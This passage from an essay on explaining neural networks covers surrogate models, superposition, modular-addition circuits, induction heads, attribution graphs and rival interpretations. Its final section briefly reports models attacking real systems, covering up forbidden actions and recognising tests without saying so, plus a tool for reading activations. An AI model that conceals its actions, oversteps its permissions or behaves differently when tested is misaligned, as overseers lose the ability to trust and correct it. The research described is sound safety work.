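| No asthma | 10% | 30% |
| Asthma | 5% | 5% |

For a 70-year-old patient with asthma, deleting the asthma from the record raises the prediction by 25 percentage points, while lowering the age changes nothing. A surrogate fitted to records similar to this one would therefore give asthma a large weight and age none. A surrogate fitted to records similar to that of a 70-year-old without asthma would give age a large weight too. No single linear equation gives all four predictions, because the effect of age depends on asthma, but a rule list can: "If asthma, 5%. Otherwise, if 65 or over, 30%. Otherwise, 10%."

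Critics object that surrogates only rationalise a network's decisions, because they follow a different procedure from the network and sometimes disagree with it. Fleisher (*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, 2022) replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their targets, yet scientists gain genuine understanding from them. In his view, a surrogate can help people understand a network without matching it perfectly or working similarly.

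The example suggests that Fleisher and his critics are each right about a different question. Let *O* be 1 for patients of 65 or over and 0 for others, and let *A* be 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for others. ReLU is the usual name for the function that turns negative sums into zero. Two small networks, each with one hidden unit, give exactly the predictions above:

10 + 20 ReLU(*O* − *A*) − 5*A*

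10 + 20*O* − 5*A* − 20 ReLU(*O* + *A* − 1)

In the top network, the hidden unit is active only for older patients without asthma, and it raises their predicted risk. In the bottom network, it is active only for older patients with asthma, and it cancels the effect of their age. The rule list fits both networks perfectly, so we cannot tell from it which network produced the predictions.

To explain why a 70-year-old patient with asthma got 5% rather than 30%, one doesn't need to know which network it was, so leaving out the difference between the networks is a harmless idealisation. But someone who asks how the network works wants to know that difference. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate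 steps to match too. The rule list is only behaviourally faithful.

Surrogates can be unreliable even as explanations of single outputs. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, reports that repeating LIME's sampling, or slightly altering the input, can produce a different explanation. He prefers surrogates that cover the whole network, such as rule lists and small decision trees, though he concedes that a small change in the training data can alter an entire tree. He also notes that surrogates differ from toy models in science because their target is another model, whereas Schelling's checkerboard has the same target as a detailed simulation of a city. A surrogate that fits well therefore shows which correlations the network uses, but not whether they reflect causes in the world.

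### How to store more features than dimensions

Researchers can also study a small network to learn about large ones. Many units in large networks respond to several unrelated features, which makes the units hard to interpret. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a mention of a famous person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated one possible reason for these mixed responses, which is that a network might represent more features than its layer has dimensions. They call this superposition.

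Their small network has to compress a list of *n* feature values into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here *x* is the list of feature values, *h* is the compressed version and *x′* is the recovered list. Each column of *W* is an arrow in *m*-dimensional space that represents one feature. The network multiplies each arrow by its feature's value and adds the results to get *h*. To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of *h* and that feature's arrow, adds a constant from *b* and applies ReLU.

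The researchers made up the data. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This is the squared error summed over all inputs and features, with each feature weighted by its importance *Iᵢ*.

Two features and one dimension are enough to show how superposition works. The network could give one feature the arrow +1 and drop the other, or give them the arrows +1 and −1. With the opposite arrows, *h* is *x₁* − *x₂*. If *x₁* is 0.8 and *x₂* is 0, then *h* is 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. Without ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. Because of this interference, storing extra features never helps a purely linear network. ReLU doesn't remove all the interference. If *x₁* is 0.8 and *x₂* is 0.5, then *h* is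 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5.

Superposition therefore reduces the loss only if the features are rarely active together. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features have an importance of 1. If the network drops a feature, the best constant output for it is the feature's average, which gives an average loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. If the network stores both features with opposite arrows and no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that value averages 1/6, so the average loss, summed over both outputs, is *p*²/3.

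| How often each feature is active | Average loss with one feature dropped | Average loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both features is better when each is active less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time. Elhage and colleagues made similar calculations for features of unequal importance and trained networks to check them. In both the calculations and the networks, the best arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied.

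A network was trained to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. With dense data, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1, each neighbour wrongly receives about 0.31. A negative bias can remove such small errors, but the arrows must then be slightly longer to compensate.

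The researchers also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they used this formula, in which Ŵᵢ is the arrow Wᵢ scaled to length 1:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature scores 1 if it has a dimension to itself, 1/2 if it is in an opposite pair and 2/5 if it is in a regular pentagon. The scores clustered at a few such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Features formed these shapes much as charges that repel each other spread out over a sphere.

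### From the small network to large ones

This is an actual explanation of the small networks, because the researchers chose the features and can inspect every arrow. For large language models it is only a how-possibly explanation, showing that units could respond to unrelated things because training on sparse features favours superposition. It meets Grüne-Yanoff's condition for a possibility worth learning about, since one might have thought a layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions.

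Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model. They also had no settled definition of a feature, and nobody can give a complete list of the features in a large language model.

Units that respond to several things are weak evidence of superposition, because they can occur without it. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, and the features' arrows are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features, although there are no more features than dimensions. Another possible sign of superposition is that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network. The web version on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, reports that vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition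 formed in the small networks. Large networks are vulnerable too, but there are other good explanations for this.

Later work has clarified what happens at larger sizes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped others, even though all the features were alike. As the researchers increased the width, the network stored more of them, until at a critical width it stored them all. This width grows roughly as

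E log(n/E)

where *E* is the average number of active features. Beyond it, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. Their theory treats the arrows as nearly random, so it does without pentagons, and it still predicts the trained networks' behaviour well. Guo and colleagues call their results only a step towards understanding large models.

Other researchers have asked what a network can compute with features in superposition, since real networks do more than recover their inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) addresses this question under openly idealised assumptions. It also notes that early theory suggested a layer might store exponentially many features, while early searches of real networks listed fewer features than the square of the number of dimensions. The shorter lists are weak evidence against the theory, because researchers choose how many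 features to search for.

### Why training produces the networks it does

Elhage and colleagues mostly explain which arrangement gives a low loss. That does not show how training reaches it, and in some experiments they had to train a network many times to find the best solution. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review mathematical work on training itself. They predict such a theory but do not claim to have one. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can measure every weight at every training step.

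Part of this work concerns networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU. In the smallest case, the output is the input multiplied by two weights in turn. Call the product of the weights *u*, and suppose that the right value, given the data, is *s*. If the weights start out equal and training proceeds in tiny steps, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

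Because *u* appears on the right, learning starts slowly when *u* is small and then accelerates. If a strong pattern with *s* = 4 and a weak one with *s* = 1 are each learned by their own pair of weights, with *u* = 0.01 at the start, the strong pattern is half learned at time 0.75 and the weak one at 2.30. At time 0.75, *u* for the weak pattern has covered only about 4% of the distance to its target. With one weight instead of two, the rate would be just *s* − *u*, and both patterns would be half learned at about 0.7. The extra layer therefore makes the network learn the patterns one after the other.

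Larger deep linear networks learn stronger patterns first in the same way, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones. The equation shows how layers could cause this order, but it doesn't show that layers are the only cause in an ordinary network.

An idealisation can also remove the thing we want to explain. If theorists let the number of units in each layer grow without limit and scale the starting weights in one common way, they can calculate the result of training exactly. But in that limit the hidden units' responses hardly change during training, so the theory cannot explain how a network learns new features. Similarly, a model without friction cannot explain why a sliding puck stops. With a different scaling, the hidden units' responses change, but the mathematics is harder.

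Some theoretical results do apply to realistic networks. One concerns the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width so that a good learning rate for a small network also works for a large one. Another result concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature *c*, a step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − *ηc*. If *c* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 25 the distance grows by half at every step.

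When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and stays there. It stops rising because the overshooting itself pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and theorists can explain this in quantitative detail. So far, they can explain only in simplified networks why the curvature rises.

Researchers also lack a general explanation of why trained networks do well on new cases, the puzzle that the random-label experiment raised. Many suspect that training favours simple functions, but they have defined "simple" precisely only in special settings. No learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so the explanation must also involve the structure of images, language and other real data. Simon and colleagues list a theory of that structure among their open problems.

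Scaling laws are another open problem. A network's loss falls along a regular curve, called a power law, as engineers increase its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. Nobody can reliably predict the curve's steepness from the data and the network's design. Superposition is one proposed explanation, and the loss that Guo and colleagues found beyond the critical width fits it. But a toy network that merely produces a similar curve would be no better evidence for this explanation than a realistic picture of tiger bush is for the model that produced it.

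Sceptics object that the networks theorists understand are far too simple to explain large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining large language models will take considerable time, and for now they hope for useful theories of parts of the system. The results on learning rates and curvature support that hope, but they do not explain why training produced the particular units that made CLIP call an apple a phone.

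### Mechanisms, mathematics and shapes

To explain how a network carries out a task, many researchers look for circuits, parts of the network proposed as the mechanism of a particular behaviour. For the small pneumonia networks, a circuit description would include which patients activate the hidden unit and how the unit changes their scores. It would also explain an individual patient's score, given that patient's record, but not why training produced one of the two networks rather than the other.

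Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into parts, finding out what each part does and showing how the parts work together. In their view, no collection of LIME's results can replace this, because such results do not show how a network will behave in new situations. Ordinary testing had not revealed that labels could mislead CLIP, but people could easily predict this once they knew about the units that respond to both images and text.

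Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this research, called mechanistic interpretability, by four requirements. Its explanations must concern the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step and be falsifiable. They admit that it can succeed only if humans can understand the procedures that let networks generalise. They conjecture that humans can, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

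Superposition is one reason to doubt that circuits will be easy to interpret. When a network represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, its weights link every feature to every other, but only because the features share too few dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central problem for moving from explaining one output to describing a network in general.

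Buijsman objects to the word "causal". Electrical events in a computer chip cause other events, but a network is a mathematical function that many chips can compute, and functions have no causes. He therefore thinks we should understand explanations of networks as mathematical, showing how the output depends on the input, or how the learned function depends on the data. Others reply that a network in use is a causal process, as when someone feeds a mammogram into a computer and the network's layers operate on it in turn.

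This disagreement makes little difference to how researchers work. Suppose someone fixes the hidden unit of the top pneumonia network at zero, and the prediction for older patients without asthma falls from 30% to 10%. An advocate of mechanisms will say the unit was a cause of the higher score, while Buijsman can say the score depends on it. He still keeps most of the methods that philosophers developed for causal explanation.

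His view is more useful where mathematics alone rules something out. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, discusses a network that has to separate two groups of numbers. Group A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and group B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If each layer has only one unit, and every unit's output can only rise or only fall as its input increases, the same is true of the network's output. A single threshold on that output cuts the number line once, so it can't separate the middle from both ends, however many layers there are. With two hidden units in one layer, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a number belongs to A if only the first is on.

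Rabiza calls this a topological explanation, meaning that it depends on how things connect and not on sizes or exact shapes, so stretching the number line would make no difference. He thinks such explanations may succeed in large networks whose parts interact too much for anyone to understand them one by one. He does not reject mechanisms, and he recommended looking for them in an earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024).

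He goes too far, however, in claiming that with two or more hidden units the network *would* classify the numbers correctly. It *could*, but training might still end with the wrong weights. Having only one hidden unit explains why the network had to fail, which Dray called explaining why-necessarily. A second unit makes success possible without guaranteeing it, as the platform in Victoria did for the catch.

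## Testing explanations of network behaviour

The two small pneumonia networks made the same predictions in different ways, so nobody could distinguish them by their predictions alone. Someone who could change the hidden unit and watch the result would soon be able to identify each network. Researchers test proposed circuits in much the same way, by changing one unit, leaving the rest of the network alone and running it again.

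### Removing a part or replacing its activity

The simplest test is to remove a part, usually by fixing its activity at zero. Researchers call this ablation, and they measure its effect by subtraction:

effect of removal = prediction with the part − prediction without it

In the top network, 10 + 20 ReLU(*O* − *A*) − 5*A*, the hidden unit raises the predicted risk of older patients without asthma. In the bottom network, 10 + 20*O* − 5*A* − 20 ReLU(*O* + *A* − 1), it lowers that of older patients with asthma. Removing it therefore changes the predictions for different people:

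| 70-year-old patient | Top network, before and after removal | Bottom network, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 30%, 10% | 30%, 30% |
| With asthma | 5%, 5% | 5%, 25% |

Removing the unit for a single older patient is enough to tell the networks apart.

Researchers can also replace a part's activity with the activity it has for a different input, which they call patching. The usual measure is how far this moves the prediction towards the one for the other input:

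share carried = (prediction after replacement − original prediction) ÷ (other input's prediction − original prediction)

Both networks predict 5% for a 70-year-old with asthma and 30% for a 70-year-old without it. The replacement test keeps the input for the patient with asthma but gives the hidden unit the value it has for the patient without asthma. In the top network, this changes the unit from 0 to 1 and raises the prediction to 25%. The unit's share of the effect is therefore (25 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or 0.8, and the rest bypasses the unit through the term −5*A*. In the bottom network, the unit changes from 1 to 0, and the prediction again rises to 25%. The test correctly shows that the unit carries most of the effect of asthma at this age, but it cannot distinguish the two networks, whereas removing the unit can.

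Removal has its own weaknesses. Suppose a unit has the value 3 for every patient, and the output layer depends on that constant. Setting the unit to zero would spoil every prediction, although the unit carries no information about any patient. Replacing its value with another patient's would change nothing, which is the correct result. Removal can also miss a part that matters. If two units carry the same information and a later layer uses whichever is larger, removing just one of them has no effect.

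An explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows only that a network could produce those outputs in the proposed way. Claiming that this network does so also requires evidence that the proposed parts exist in it and that its outputs depend on them as proposed.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to give the remainder when the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112 is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Most language models are transformers, which have attention layers that control how much information each position in the input takes from the others.

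The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for all of these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The network's behaviour was then about as well understood as behaviour can be, since it nearly always gave the right sum. That revealed almost nothing about its method. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and proposed this algorithm:

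1. Place each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, and represent it by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency.
2. Combine the two inputs into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is right and lower otherwise.
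4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the candidate with the highest total.

A single frequency would leave little margin for error, because the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answers one above and one below it each score about −2.

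Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their explanation. The activity of every part of the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, which suggested circles but did not show how the network used them. The weights leading to the output consisted almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies. Along each of the ten directions defined by these weights, the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explained more than 90% of the variance in the hidden units' activity. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with those from the formula, the error on new pairs became even smaller.

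Removing the five frequencies also left the network doing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Together these results make a strong case that the network actually uses the proposed algorithm, because they show that the algorithm's parts are there and that the network's answers depend on them.

The explanation also helped the researchers study training. They followed the circular method as it developed by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The method grew gradually, well before the sudden rise in accuracy, which came when a training rule that shrinks weights removed what the network had memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the case as evidence that studying circuits can explain how networks learn as well as how they work.

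### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that only some small transformers do modular addition this way. They trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. The other had constant attention, which means it always weighted all inputs equally.

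The Clock has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's, which ordinary attention makes possible. The network with constant attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which also places both numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them. For each answer, all these halfway points lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from which pair of thin, opposite slices the point falls in. This requires only an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, since |*x*| is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

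The two algorithms score a candidate answer *c* as follows:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance from the centre of the circle to the halfway point. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one comes first, but it makes the right answer harder to pick out when the inputs are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the scores for the right answer would be:

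| Sum | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre. The same is true of 11 and 5. The Pizza therefore gives the same result for both sums, although the correct answers are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network gets around this by using several circles, with different pairs nearly opposite on each.

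Zhong and colleagues used this difference to work out what each network was doing. In the network with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two inputs were. Scores for pairs the same distance apart varied only 0.17 times as much as scores for pairs in general, compared with 0.85 times in the network with ordinary attention.

They also calculated how each score would respond to a tiny change in the representation of either input. In the Pizza algorithm, only the point halfway between the two representations matters, so changing one input should have the same effect as changing the other. On a scale where 1 means the effects are the same, the result was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the other.

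Finally, they removed all but one of the circles. The network with constant attention then got only 33% of sums right, and it failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. The accuracy of the other network did not depend on distance. With three circles, the networks got 91% and 100% right.

For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores on each single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed a good fit. A good fit is much stronger evidence for an explanation when researchers have compared it with the fit of a plausible alternative.

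The algorithm a network learns can change abruptly as researchers vary the network's width or the strength of its attention. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others use more complicated methods. So the explanation Nanda and colleagues gave is right about their network, but it may not be right about another network that learned the same task.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. A number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller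 factors like this, but a unit tuned to one frequency still responds only to numbers that are close together on its circle. Combining several frequencies leaves one answer. Squaring the modulus only about doubles the number of frequencies a network needs.

They found that this account fitted both kinds of transformer and also simpler one- to four-layer networks without attention. Like the abstract account of tiger bush, which can be true of many hillsides that differ in detail, it explains what the networks have in common. It cannot explain why only one of them has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because that trouble comes from taking the halfway point between them.

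Other attempts to generalise have been less successful. Researchers once proposed that the Clock was a special case of a method networks would also use to combine reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that a later team trained networks under identical conditions, analysed them and found a different mechanism.

### Induction heads in small and large models

Modular addition has a definite right answer, and the networks trained on it are tiny. Researchers have much less control when they study language models, and the evidence often gets weaker as the models get larger. Induction heads are an example. Language models predict the later words of a passage better than the early ones and can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads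 are responsible for most of it.

An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Tamblyn" and, a page later, "Mrs" appears again. A head in an early layer has stored, alongside each word, the word that came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this to find the word that followed "Mrs" last time, and raises the score for "Tamblyn" as the next word.

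Olsson's team found that induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and that in-context learning improved abruptly in the same period. One-layer models cannot normally form induction heads, and they showed no abrupt improvement. When the team changed the design so that one-layer models could form them, the improvement appeared in those models too. Removing the induction heads from small models made in-context learning much worse.

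They did not run the removal test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights. For these they relied mainly on the timing, which would have been the same for anything else that formed in that period. They therefore called their evidence strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, and correlational for large ones.

Others have since run removal tests on larger models, with mixed results. In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova removed the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads from models with 8 billion and 20 billion weights, and performance on abstract pattern-matching tasks fell by up to about a third. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Across 12 models, learning from examples depended mostly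 on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads belonged to both kinds, and once they allowed for this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads made little difference.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads early in training and change later. If so, induction heads could have appeared at the same time as in-context learning even if finished models mostly use other heads for it. The studies also used different measures. Olsson's team compared how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with examples. Induction heads may explain much of the difference in prediction but little of the accuracy on tasks. They are an actual cause of in-context learning in small models, but the claim that they produce most of it in large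 ones now looks doubtful, at least for learning from examples.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model then in commercial use. A single unit in such a model can respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the network that had many more units, with few active at once. They could usually say what each new unit, called a feature, responded to. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer.

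One prompt asked for 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining roughly 36 with roughly 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method does give 95, so the reply is a good how-possibly explanation, but the graph doesn't contain these steps. Haiku's training data contained many human-written explanations of arithmetic, and the model could learn to produce such explanations separately from learning to add.

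The graph also needs testing, because it describes the substitute and may misdescribe Haiku. The team suppressed or activated features in Haiku itself and checked whether later features and answers changed as the graph predicted. A similar test, replacing one activity with another, could also distinguish the graph from the school method, but only if the two accounts predict different answers. They do if the activity for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is replaced with the activity for "ends in 1 plus ends in 2". On the school method there would be nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. On the graph's account the estimate of about 92 would stay the same and only the last digit would change, giving 93. Using the activity for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" instead would not distinguish them, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and both accounts predict 98.

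A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore a hypothesis, and researchers should test it like any other. It may be correct in some cases, but coming from the model is little evidence for it, because training can reward a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the computation. Attribution graphs are also limited, since each one covers a single prompt and omits how attention heads come to attend to particular tokens. The team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

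### When too many explanations pass

The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms in different networks. A harder problem arises if several explanations pass the same tests in one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One can build XOR from simpler logical steps in more than one way:

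| *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* | Not both | XOR, if both steps hold | *A* but not *B* | *B* but not *A* | XOR, if either step holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its units. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry out its steps.

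Researchers first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logical steps that fitted the activity of each unit in these circuits. This gave an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched for ways to match each one to the network. To test a match, they changed the result of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 matches that passed every such test, with at least one for each algorithm.

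Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from the algorithm search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logical tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond about four did not lower them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

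More than one interpretation of a unit can fit every observation of it. Suppose a unit's activity is *A* + *B*, where each input is 0 or 1. If any activity above 0 counts as "on", the unit computes "*A* or *B*". If only 2 counts as "on", it computes "*A* and *B*". Neither interpretation is exactly false, but each discards a difference that the other keeps. Described more fully, the unit counts how many inputs are 1.

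At least some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be partial descriptions of the same process, which would make the total less alarming than it looks. But a researcher who found only one would probably report it as *the* algorithm, and the usual tests would not reveal the mistake.

Scientists in other fields often face rival explanations because they lack data, as the researcher with a map of a segregated city did. The data on the XOR network were complete, since anyone can calculate the activity of every unit for any input. Rival explanations remained because the tests were too weak to use all of that information.

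One remedy is to make the tests stricter. Under the theory of causal abstraction, which inspired the replacement tests, an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. A unit that counts to two would then not qualify as "*A* or *B*" if later units responded differently to 1 and 2. Méloux and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of test. Zhong and colleagues did this when they compared the Clock and the Pizza, and it worked well there, partly because they had two precise hypotheses with different predictions.

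Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest judging explanations of networks by virtues that scientists value elsewhere, such as simplicity and how much they unify. In the experiments with logical tasks, though, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different account merely because it has one more unit. Training rewards a network for low error, not directly for using an algorithm that people would find simple. If training often produces a patchwork of local solutions, as Freeborn argues, the most unified explanation may be false.

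One could also accept several explanations and ask only that they be useful. Physicists do something like this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion by different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute that shows a drawback of this tolerance. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a replacement test can activate a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. The output then changes as predicted, even though that pathway does not usually produce it. The following year Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use explanations found this way to predict and manipulate the network.

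That is a fair defence for someone who wants to steer a network. But a pathway the network does not normally use shows only how it could produce the behaviour, so it does not explain why the network behaved as it did on a particular occasion.

Nobody knows how serious the problem is in large language models, because researchers cannot list all their circuits. There might also be fewer rival accounts of a model that has to do many things at once, as the experiments with several tasks suggest. Méloux and colleagues grant that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

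### Interpretability research in late 2026

Two of the best-known research groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, co-wrote the paper. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cites as one influence Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

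Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models into interpretable components and show how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the previous year the team focused more on research likely to help with safety work immediately or within 18 months. He gives practical reasons for the change. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less.

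These are still how-actually questions, but narrower ones. An explanation of why a model covered up an action on a particular occasion has to identify what made a difference in that case, just as an explanation of segregation in a single city does. It does not have to cover how the model does arithmetic.

Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates this activity into ordinary language. One copy of a language model is trained to describe a set of activations in words, and a second copy is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information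 in the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly rewards true descriptions, if at all. A description that is wrong about what the model was doing with a text might still help the second copy, for example by giving clues about the text itself. The descriptions are hypotheses, like Haiku's account of its arithmetic, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

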